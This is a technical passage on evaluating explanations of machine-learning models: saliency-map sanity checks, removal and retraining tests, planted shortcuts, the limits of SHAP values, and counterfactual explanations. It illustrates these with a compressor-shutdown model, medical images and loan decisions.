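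A program that ignored the model and printed new random dots each time would do very well on these tests, because no two of its maps would be alike. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved a version of this for structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two pictures look. Plain gradients are noisy, so noise may partly explain their good results.

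Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. Randomising the top layers does not change the lower ones, so if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the score cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so there was little reason for the map to change.

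In the same paper, Binder and colleagues tested the maps by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients on this test, although plain gradients had done better on the test with random weights. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

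The choice of images also affects the result. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the check on this task.

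For object detectors, the result depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three detectors and scored by eye how the maps changed, with 7 as the best score. All four methods they tried scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it handles ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two behave alike on that detector. The scores come from only 15 images, but they are a good reason not to rely on a test of a different network.

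An engineer should therefore run the test on the installed model with typical images, and keep the signs of the attributions. If the map hardly changes when all the weights are randomized, it should not serve as a reason for a decision. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the map is correct, because a program that wrongly reversed the sign of every attribution would pass as easily as a correct one.

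### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

Removal tests check whether the highest-ranked inputs affect the output. In a deletion test, software replaces the top-ranked pixels or readings step by step and records how quickly the score falls. An insertion test starts with everything replaced and restores the top-ranked inputs first, so the score should rise quickly. Evaluators usually summarize each test by the area under its curve.

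The software has to put something in place of what it removes, and this choice can decide the result. For the compressor's shutdown, SHAP ranks V first against the fleet and T first against the healthy machine. A deletion test of these two orders gives:

| Removed readings become | Remove V, then T | Remove T, then V | Faster fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, as in the healthy machine | 0.70, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | T first |
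| Averaged over the fleet | 0.70, 0.52, 0.37 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.37 | V first |

Two lists of SHAP values computed from different backgrounds can both be correct, but each scores better than the other when the test uses its own background. Anyone testing SHAP values should therefore fill in removed readings from the same background as the explanation. Otherwise, a correct list may fail the test because it was computed from a different background.

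In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for linear models in general. When zeros replace the removed pixels, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score. When the software adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible score. Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 methods on a large image network, using over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion rankings changed a great deal depending on what replaced the removed pixels.

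Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, as the test starts from an image with no content. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon a method makes the image look natural. Many of the blank or noisy starting images also led the network to predict some class confidently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) likewise found that black inputs could produce high confidence, and showed that a map can be optimised directly for its insertion score.

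One sensible precaution is to compare the explanation with a random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this for SHAP values on 30 sales series. Masking positions in SHAP's order damaged the forecasts much faster than masking them at random, and the result held for five random draws of the background. This is good evidence that the rankings contain information about the model, though it does not show that each position has the right rank. As another precaution, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats its image tests with two kinds of replacement.

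Removal tests can also make a correct explanation look wrong. In the saturated network with two lesions, either lesion is enough for the full score, so removing one doesn't change it. A map that correctly splits the credit between them therefore seems wrong until the test removes the second lesion too.

### Retraining after removal

A model's output may fall because the removed pixels mattered or because the damaged image no longer resembles anything from training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there.

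Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), uses the explanation method being tested to rank the pixels of every training and test image. It replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour and trains new networks on the altered images. Accuracy should fall more when the ranking is better. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar results on small photographs. When DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

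Retraining removes much of the confusion about damaged images, but it tests a new model instead of the installed one. Suppose a compressor model uses temperature sensor A and ignores sensor B, which always gives the same reading as A. If an engineer removes A and retrains, the new model will use B and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, A would then seem hardly to matter, although the installed model depends on it completely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant and recommend testing many levels of removal, which would show a sharp drop in accuracy once both sensors were gone. These tests still would not show which sensor the installed model uses.

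An artificial example in Hooker and colleagues' paper has a related weakness. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the answer, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the other 12 features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining but did not change with retraining. They take this as evidence for retraining, since the 12 features were supposed to be useless. But all 16 features contained the same noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four, much as an engineer might subtract the air temperature from a bearing's temperature. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the fitted model depended on the 12 features, while the test with retraining showed that a new model could predict the answer just as accurately without them.

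ROAR also favours maps with large connected patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph without using a model to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. A scattered pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, whereas a rectangle may cover the bird's whole head.

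They then blurred saliency maps before using them to choose pixels. Blurring a map doesn't use the model, so it cannot add information about the model, but it still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The success of smooth methods under ROAR is therefore much less impressive, and a fair comparison needs both random rectangles and random pixels as controls.

Other researchers have tried to repair the test. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a successor, ROAD, which addresses the problem that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. ROAD fills the hole with estimated values instead of retraining. Song and colleagues found that blurring helped on ROAD too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. Two newer tests, F-Fidelity and GOAR, also try to reduce the effect of unnatural images.

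For a single shutdown or scan, it is better to run the removal test on the installed model without retraining. The engineer can try at least two kinds of replacement values for the removed inputs and compare the results with random removals of the same size and shape. ROAR compares explanation methods over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a single shutdown is right.

### Planting a shortcut

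Researchers can also train a model so that they know what it bases its decisions on. They plant a shortcut in the training data, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer but isn't a valid basis for it, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. If the trained model relies on the mark, the explanation should show it.

Birchfield works through a small example with photographs of cats and cars, using 300 training images of each. One network learned from the original photographs. Another learned from copies in which every car had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner.

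| Network | Accuracy without marker | Accuracy with marker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original photographs | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with marked cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The second network looks better than the first only when the marker is present. The 98% is possible only if the test cats had no marker, because a network that has learned "white square means car" would call a marked cat a car. A hospital that tested a model on its own marked X-rays could get a similarly inflated figure.

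Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the corner square:

| Network and test images | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, with marker | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, with marker | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, without marker | 56% | 92% |

Both methods found the shortcut when the marker was there, and neither gave a false alarm for the original network. In the last row, the maps highlight an empty corner. This makes sense at least for the gradient, because brightening that corner would make the network more likely to output "car". A clinician who saw a bright patch over an empty corner of an X-ray might dismiss it as an error in the map when it was a sign of a problem with the model.

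Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM was the more trustworthy detector here. That is fair for this example, but the example involves only one marker and one small network. Birchfield also knew which corner to check, which made the test easier.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user does not know about the shortcut a model relies on. The researchers planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class paired with that shortcut. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

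For models that relied on the tag, the maps highlighted it when it was in the image. On the hand X-rays, their structural similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably showed the blurred background, which is unsurprising because a blur has no outline to highlight and covers much of the picture.

Without the tag in the images, the user would have to notice something odd about maps of ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the maps from shortcut models resembled those from normal models. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation on the hand X-rays, so a user would have had little to notice. It was 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak by the paper's own standard. Those maps did differ, but two normal models trained separately would also give somewhat different maps, and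 nothing in the difference would indicate a missing tag.

False alarms were common too. Normal models hardly responded to the tag, but their maps of tagged images still resembled the ideal tag map, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.63 on the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog images. A radiologist could therefore see the tag highlighted and wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. Running the model with and without the tag would show directly whether it did.

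The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether dog-breed models were ready for use. People who were not warned of a possible shortcut did not clearly reject the defective models, whichever explanation they saw. People who saw SmoothGrad maps did not reject these models even after a warning.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argued that the similarity measures were hard to interpret, and showed that maps of pure noise could score close to ideal maps. They instead trained a second network to classify whether a single map came from a model with a shortcut. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing.

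The second network was right 72–83% of the time with Integrated Gradients maps from one set of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time with maps from another, where guessing would give 50%. On the second set, it did nearly as well with images from unrelated classes that contained no marker. People could see nothing unusual in those maps.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Maps can contain traces of a shortcut that are invisible to people. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their detector on dozens of models that had the shortcut it was meant to detect, so they already knew about the shortcut. A hospital that could build such a collection would also know what to test for, and could test for it by editing the images.

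### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

In medicine, a common test compares the highlighted region with the outline a radiologist draws around the disease. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. All eight located the disease less well than networks trained to find it, and each failed at least one of the paper's four criteria, which included a randomisation test. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method but clearly worse than the radiologists, especially for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

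These results are a good reason not to use a saliency map to decide where to put a needle. They are much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the overlap with a radiologist's outline depends on the model as well as the map. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and does not overlap the outline, so it scores worse than an unfaithful map that happens to highlight the lung. Agreement with a radiologist measures plausibility, or how well the map matches what an expert would expect to see.

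An explanation can look plausible and still score poorly on a removal test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared many methods on everyday photographs with outlined objects. The brightest point of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell inside the object 83% of the time, compared with 46% for a random map. But on a pixel-removal score where higher is better, Grad-CAM++ got 1.25 and the random map got 1.59. A good location score therefore cannot replace a test of faithfulness. The lower removal score does not prove that Grad-CAM++ is unfaithful, since removing scattered pixels may damage an image more than removing a connected patch.

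Even so, a mismatch between the map and the outline is useful to a clinician. Either the map is wrong or the model uses something outside the diseased area, and both call for further tests. A match is reassuring only if the map has already passed tests that involve the model.

### Tabular data with a known answer

With tabular data, researchers can write the formula that produces the outcomes and then check whether explanations recover it. Cickovic and Serafino did this in *Explainability in machine learning*, published on the Bank of England's staff blog in June 2026. They generated 50,000 rows with 50 features and made the outcome a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, and compared each ranking with the order of the true weights. They repeated this 500 times.

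When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true order. When the features were correlated, mostly mildly (median about 0.2), the typical rank correlation with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods have difficulty identifying what drives a model's behaviour. Their experiment does not quite show that, because it compares the explanations with the formula used to generate the data, not with the fitted models. If two temperature sensors matter equally in the formula but a model uses only one, an explanation that correctly leaves out the other would score worse, although the mistake, if it is one, lies in the model.

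The linear regressions in the study could help separate the two kinds of error. Their fitted coefficients are visible, so researchers can compare SHAP values with what each model computes, after allowing for how widely each feature varies. A large disagreement would count against the explanation. If SHAP values agreed with the fitted model but not with the true formula, the explanation would be faithful to the model, but the model would have learned something different from the process that generated the data.

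## What an attribution lets you conclude about the model

When an attribution has passed all these checks and its values are exact, the safety officer still has to work out what those values imply about the model's behavior. Even for the compressor, a positive value does not imply that a higher reading would raise the score, nor does a zero imply that the model ignores the reading.

### What the sign means

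In a machine from the same fleet with both alarms off, the temperature alarm (T) gets a SHAP value of 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15, yet the score would rise by 0.3 if the alarm came on. As with the ImmunoScore's white-cell count, the sign of the SHAP value depends on the background.

A careful reader can allow for this by checking whether the reading is above or below its average. That works for straight-line models and fails for curved ones. Consider a model with one input,

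f(x) = x² − x

and explain its output at x = 1 by comparison with the points 0.775 and −0.775. The output is 0 at x = 1, about −0.17 at 0.775 and about 1.38 at −0.775. The two comparison outputs average 0.6, and since there is only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

The output increases with x at the case, x = 1, where the slope is 2x − 1 = 1, and by x = 1.1 it has risen to 0.11. A reader would expect it to fall, because the attribution is negative and the case lies above both comparison points. But the attribution depends only on the outputs at the case and the two comparison points, which don't determine how the output changes just above or below the case.

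### What a zero means

T got a SHAP value of 0 because the background held only machines with that alarm on, although switching it off would lower the score by 0.3. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with an ordinary background.

Their model has two on/off inputs, here called A and B. It returns 1 whenever A is on. When A is off, it returns 1.5 if B is on and −0.5 if B is off. All four combinations are equally common, and the case to explain has both inputs on.

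The model's average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only A known and 1.25 with only B known. Revealing A first raises the average by 0.25, and revealing it after B lowers the average by 0.25. A's SHAP value is the mean of these two changes, which is 0, and B's is 0.25. But turning B off in this case leaves the output at 1, while turning A off raises it to 1.5. An engineer who relied on the SHAP values would therefore inspect sensor B instead of A.

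Létoffé and colleagues call such values misleading and constructed a similar example in which the output changes continuously. They want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. Their criticism may be too harsh, since the values correctly describe how revealing each input shifts the model's average output, even though they are a poor guide to which input could change the output in this particular case.

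The problem also appears outside invented trees. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's ranking with one based on which sets of features fix the model's output, using ten tabular datasets. The average overlap between the two rankings ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is fair for the lowest figures but not for the highest.

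Engineers often average the absolute SHAP values over many cases and drop features whose average is near zero. This is also unsafe. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model that clearly depends on a feature whose marginal SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. Two temperature sensors that always agree can show how the values cancel:

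| Sensor A | Sensor B | Model's output | Share of the fleet | SHAP value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Cold | 0 | Half | 0 |
| Hot | Hot | 1 | Half | 0 |
| Hot | Cold | 1 | None | – |
| Cold | Hot | 2 | None | – |

Sensor A has a SHAP value of zero on every machine in the fleet. But if it fails on a hot machine and reads "cold", the model's output jumps from 1 to 2. The marginal method does run the model on the two input combinations that never occur, but their effects on A's SHAP value cancel.

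As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately, which creates the missing combinations, and then computing SHAP values for the shuffled rows. In the table's example, A now gets 0.25 or −0.25 on every row. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every such combination, the model's output does not depend on that feature across those combinations. For KernelSHAP, they also show that a small average value on shuffled data means the feature has little effect on the output, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly.

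Marginal SHAP gives exactly zero to an input that the model ignores, so an exactly computed value other than zero proves, without shuffling, that the model uses the input somewhere. In Létoffé and colleagues' example, the model uses B, but only when A is off.

### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the trouble with x² − x is general. Suppose an officer wants to know whether a slightly higher reading would raise the output, and adopts some rule that answers yes or no after looking at the attribution. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the true answer is yes. Its specificity is its chance of answering no when the true answer is no. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is

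specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so it reaches this limit without using the attribution.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any simple behaviour near the case with different behaviour further away, as neural networks are. Finally, it assumes that the comparison points do not all lie in the small region that the question is about.

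The proof constructs two models that share an attribution but behave differently near the case. For x² − x, a suitable partner is

g(x) = 0.6(1 − x)

Both models return 0 at x = 1 and average 0.6 over the two comparison points, so both get an attribution of −0.6. But f rises at x = 1 and g falls. A rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model rises at x = 1 must return yes with the same probability p for both models. It is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

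The general proof shows that models with other pairs of behaviours near the case can also have matching attributions. It leaves each model's behaviour near the case unchanged and adjusts its outputs further away until the attributions match. Better SHAP software cannot distinguish these models, because the SHAP values in the proof are already exact.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. The gradient at x = 1 is 1 for f and −0.6 for g, which distinguishes the two models. But a gradient describes a model only near the input. If the slope can change by at most β for each unit of x, its sign cannot change within a distance of |slope|/β. For x² − x at x = 1, that distance is 1/2, and the slope does change sign at x = 0.5.

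### Whether the worst case matters

The theorem shows only that attributions may be no better than guessing for the worst model in a very large class. A rule that fails on some strange network might still work on the one a hospital has installed.

Bilodeau and colleagues use the family axⁿ − x to show that attributions can also mislead on average, even among simple formulas. With n = 2 and the same comparison points, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. For every a between 0.5 and 2.5, the attribution is negative even though the output rises with x. If a is drawn uniformly from 0 to 3, the attribution's sign is misleading two times out of three.

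They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than guessing here too. Plain gradients did better in some of the comparisons, as expected when the question is about small changes. Results from eighty networks can't establish how often attributions mislead in practice, and they show little about the tree models common in hospitals and plants. But they suggest that the theorem has practical relevance. An officer who wants to rely on an attribution needs some reason to think that attributions are reliable for the installed model.

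### What the reader must already know about the model

SHAP values can tell you much more about a model if you already know a little about its form. Suppose the officer knows that the compressor model is additive, with one term for each on/off alarm, and how common each alarm is in the fleet. The officer can then calculate the whole formula from the SHAP values. The coefficient of V is 0.18/(1 − 0.1) = 0.2, the coefficient of T is 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3, and subtracting both from the model's output of 0.7 leaves the constant, 0.2. Without that knowledge, many other models would fit the same two SHAP values.

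*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, revised in November) turns this idea into a definition. A user starts with a class of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees. After seeing the output for one case, the user can rule out every model that would have given a different output. Seeing the explanation as well lets the user rule out every model that would have had a different explanation.

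An explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other cases, there is a positive probability that it rules out some outputs the model could otherwise have given. This is a very low bar, because an explanation can meet it by restricting the outputs only in a tiny region around the explained case.

If a model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one case rules out nothing about its outputs for any finite sample of other cases. Someone could take any model that gives the observed output for the case and bend it in a tiny region around that case until its slope there equals the reported gradient, without changing its output for any case in the sample. The same problem arises if the model is linear except for tiny wiggles, because the gradient can then describe a wiggle instead of the overall trend.

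Gradients become informative when there is a limit on how fast the model's slope can change, as well as on how steep it can be. A limit on steepness alone does not help, because the slope can stay within that limit and still reverse over a very short distance. Gradients are also informative for polynomials whose degree and coefficients are both bounded.

The SHAP values for one case don't determine what a decision tree of unlimited depth outputs for the other cases in a sample. A case's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact reading with that case. A deep enough tree can put every other case in the sample in its own tiny leaf, where no input shares a reading with the explained case. The tree can then return anything for those other cases and keep the same SHAP values.

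Even in an additive model whose terms are unlimited trees, the SHAP value for an age of 43 is exactly the model's term for age 43 minus that term's average, and it gives no information about age 44. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations has the same limitation.

SHAP becomes informative when the depth of the tree is limited, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves and so cannot set its outputs independently everywhere. This limit may be of little use for a real forest. A thousand trees of depth 6 are equivalent to one tree with a depth of up to 6,000, which could have 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ leaves. The forest's depth is limited, but the limit is far too loose for an officer to conclude anything about the next machine.

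The negative results are also strict because they concern whether an explanation rules out any behaviour with certainty. An engineer might be satisfied with "very unlikely", but Günther and colleagues leave that weaker standard for future research. They also say that explanations remain useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. An officer justifying a shutdown needs stronger evidence, about how this particular model behaves in cases close to the one at hand.

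### Three misreadings of a SHAP value

Much of that evidence is available to anyone who can run the model. In their paper on explanation cards, which are short documents that accompany an explanation, Günther and colleagues describe a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor also has a plot of the SHAP values for age across many patients. There are three conclusions the doctor might easily draw:

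| Misreading | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases get similar values | Other patients of about 43 also have values near −0.22 | SHAP values are stable near the case |
| Extrapolation | A patient of 53 has a value of 0, so this patient would score higher at 53 | The model is additive, at least near the case |
| Monotonicity | The values rise with age, so the predicted risk rises with age | The model is additive near the case, and the values rise throughout the range |

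All three can fail on ordinary models. In a random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit, some patients of almost the same age as the explained patient had positive SHAP values for age, and others had negative ones. In a model of 100 boosted trees, each of depth 3, the SHAP values for age rose steadily with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, but increasing only that patient's age lowered the predicted risk.

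The second result is possible because the output is the sum of all the SHAP values, and changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. For example, a model might treat chest pain during exercise as a warning sign only at certain ages. The plot for age doesn't show the resulting change in the SHAP value for chest pain.

To test stability, choose a region around the case and a tolerance εⱼ for each feature j. The values are locally stable if, for every case x in the region,

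|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ

where φⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j and x₀ is the explained case. By completeness, the output itself can then vary by at most the sum of the tolerances. If the tolerances for a machine that scores 0.7 add up to 0.1, every machine in the region scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values with such a guarantee are informative even for unlimited trees, provided the tolerances are small enough. Checking a sample of neighbours supports the guarantee but does not prove it for the whole region.

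The test for additivity measures how much a feature's SHAP value varies among cases with the same reading for that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d features, an additive model can approximate the real one in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This bound is loose when there are many features. With 22 features and ε = 0.0001, it allows a root-mean-square error of 0.22 on a score between 0 and 1. It is better to measure the error directly by fitting a curve to each feature's SHAP values, adding the curves, and comparing the sum with the model's output.

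Günther and colleagues define the region as the smallest box that contains the 50 nearest neighbours. In one of their examples, the box covers ages 29 to 62 and cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl. Few doctors would call patients across those ranges similar. A smaller box would be more convincing, but might contain too few patients for the test.

For every patient in the region, the last check varies age with the other readings fixed and records how the output changes. The largest and smallest changes form an envelope around the plot. The doctor can use the plot to estimate how the output changes with age only if this envelope is narrow. Because the check runs the model on changed inputs, the doctor could learn the effect of age from its results even without the SHAP values.

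### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach. Once someone has stated precisely what they want to know, simply running the model many times can beat far more elaborate attribution methods. For a tabular model, the procedure is short:

1. State the claim with a range, such as "this patient's score falls as systolic blood pressure rises from 77 to 110".
2. Keep the other readings fixed, vary the one in question across the range, and record the output each time.
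3. If the claim is also about similar patients, repeat this for each of them and report the largest and smallest changes.
4. If several readings could change together, vary them together as well, because changing them one at a time misses interactions.

For tree models, an engineer can compute exactly how the output changes with one reading. The output changes only at the cut-offs in the trees, so one run between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs gives the complete curve. A thousand trees with 64 leaves each have 63,000 cut-offs in total, or about 2,900 per feature on average if there are 22 features. Neural networks have no such list of cut-offs, and a finite number of runs can miss a narrow spike unless the engineer knows how fast the output can change.

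Varying many features together takes many more evaluations of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that needs about 20,000. To see where such numbers come from, suppose the behaviour occurs in 40% of the range of each feature. If only one feature varies, five random runs have at least a 90% chance of finding the behaviour. If ten features vary together and all must fall in the right part of their ranges, each run succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, so a 90% chance takes about 22,000 runs.

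Querying the model directly can take less computation than many SHAP explanations. With the settings Hwang and colleagues used, KernelSHAP runs the model up to 102,400 times to explain a single decision. For most tabular models, saving computation is therefore a weak reason to rely on an attribution instead of direct queries.

Direct queries can also produce impossible inputs, such as a patient whose systolic pressure is below the diastolic. The engineer can leave out such combinations more easily than with marginal SHAP, and can record the range tested.

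An image can be changed in far too many ways to test them all, and changing one pixel at a time rarely affects the score. A saliency map can help by suggesting which region to change. The engineer then edits that region, perhaps by replacing a lesion with healthy tissue, and runs the network again. The change in the score is evidence about the network whether or not the map was right.

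## From the score to the recommended action

SHAP values and saliency maps explain the model's score, but the officer has to answer for the action based on it. With the fleet as the baseline, SHAP assigns 0.18 to the compressor's vibration alarm and 0.15 to its temperature alarm. But if vibration had been normal, the score would have been 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.45, and the model would still have recommended shutdown. If temperature had been normal, the score would have been 0.4, and the compressor would have kept running.

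The vibration alarm never affects this decision. Temperature alone takes the score to 0.5 and vibration alone takes it only to 0.4, so the model recommends shutdown exactly when the temperature alarm is on. The SHAP values are correct, because vibration did raise the score more than temperature did, relative to the fleet. But an officer who read them as reasons for the shutdown would mistakenly send someone to check the vibration sensor.

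### Counterfactual explanations and sufficient sets

Two other kinds of explanation describe the decision itself. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have decided differently, and the most useful ones change as little as possible. A sufficient set is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. For the compressor, turning T off gives a counterfactual explanation, and "T is on" is a sufficient set.

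Both depend on the threshold. When both alarms are on, three possible thresholds give:

| Threshold | Model recommends shutdown when | Smallest changes that cancel it | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Either alarm is on | Turn off both V and T | V alone; T alone |
| 0.45 | T is on | Turn off T | T alone |
| 0.60 | Both alarms are on | Turn off V; turn off T | V and T together |

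The SHAP values of the score are the same in every row, because the threshold is not part of the score.

At a threshold of 0.35, either alarm alone is enough to trigger the shutdown, so clearing just one doesn't cancel it. An officer who replaced each alarm in turn with a normal reading would see the same recommendation both times and might conclude that neither alarm mattered. The sufficient sets correct that impression. At a threshold of 0.60, the shutdown requires both alarms, so clearing either one keeps the machine running.

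Any change to the input that alters the decision must include at least one feature from every sufficient set. Létoffé and colleagues use this relationship to compute one kind of explanation from the other, and trace the relationship to 1980s work on fault diagnosis.

Finding a counterfactual explanation only requires rerunning the model. Proving that a set of features is sufficient is harder, because it means showing that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the decision. Fast methods exist for some kinds of model, including single decision trees. For more complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the set against a sample of cases, so there could still be an exception outside the sample. Checking every combination avoids this, but it can reject a set because of a combination of readings that no real patient could have.

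### Why importance weights do not explain decisions

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that a feature can have a large weight and no effect on the decision. One of their examples has three on/off features, all on in the case to explain, and the score

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC

The system acts if the score is at least 1, and here it is 22. SHAP starts from a reference with everything off and turns on A, B and C one at a time. C adds 20 to the score when it is turned on last, 10 when it is second, and nothing when it is first. Each position occurs in two of the six possible orders, so C's SHAP value is the average, 10. A and B get 6 each.

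C has the largest value but never changes the decision. It adds to the score only when A or B is on, and then the score is already at least 1. The only way to stop the system from acting is to turn off both A and B.

Applying SHAP to the decision, coded as 1 for acting and 0 for not acting, still does not show which features must change to reverse it. C then gets 0, and A and B get 0.5 each, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a system that acts only when A and B are both on gets the same three values, even though turning off either feature would stop that system from acting. Likewise, with the healthy machine as the reference, each compressor alarm gets 0.5 whether the threshold is 0.35 or 0.60, so the officer cannot tell whether one alarm has to clear or both.

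They also found this with real loan data from Lending Club. Their simulated lender refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the loan amount and annual income. Resetting either to the average would have been enough for approval. If the threshold had been 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes. But SHAP gave each feature 0.5 either way.

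One drawback of counterfactual explanations is that a single decision can have many of them. This applicant had 15 when all 12 features could change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest ranking them by how useful they are to the reader. For example, telling a man that the system would not have warned him of a heart attack if he were a woman gives him nothing to act on.

Someone also has to choose the values that the features are reset to, much as someone has to choose SHAP's background data. Another applicant asked for a loan of $28,000, $16,122 above the average, and one explanation for the refusal was that the loan was too large. But the loan was only $123 larger than a model of approved applicants predicted for someone similar, and with that prediction as the reset value, the only explanation was low income. Resetting a feature to its average also doesn't find the smallest change that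 would get the loan approved. The first explanation shows that a loan of about $11,900 would have been approved, but the applicant might want to know whether $20,000 would have been too.

The advice may also fail if something else changes in the meantime. Günther and colleagues therefore present the advice together with its limits. In their example from German credit data, a decision tree would approve an applicant who saved 100 marks. Saving more would also work, and the applicant's housing makes no difference, but opening a checking account or changing jobs could undo the approval.

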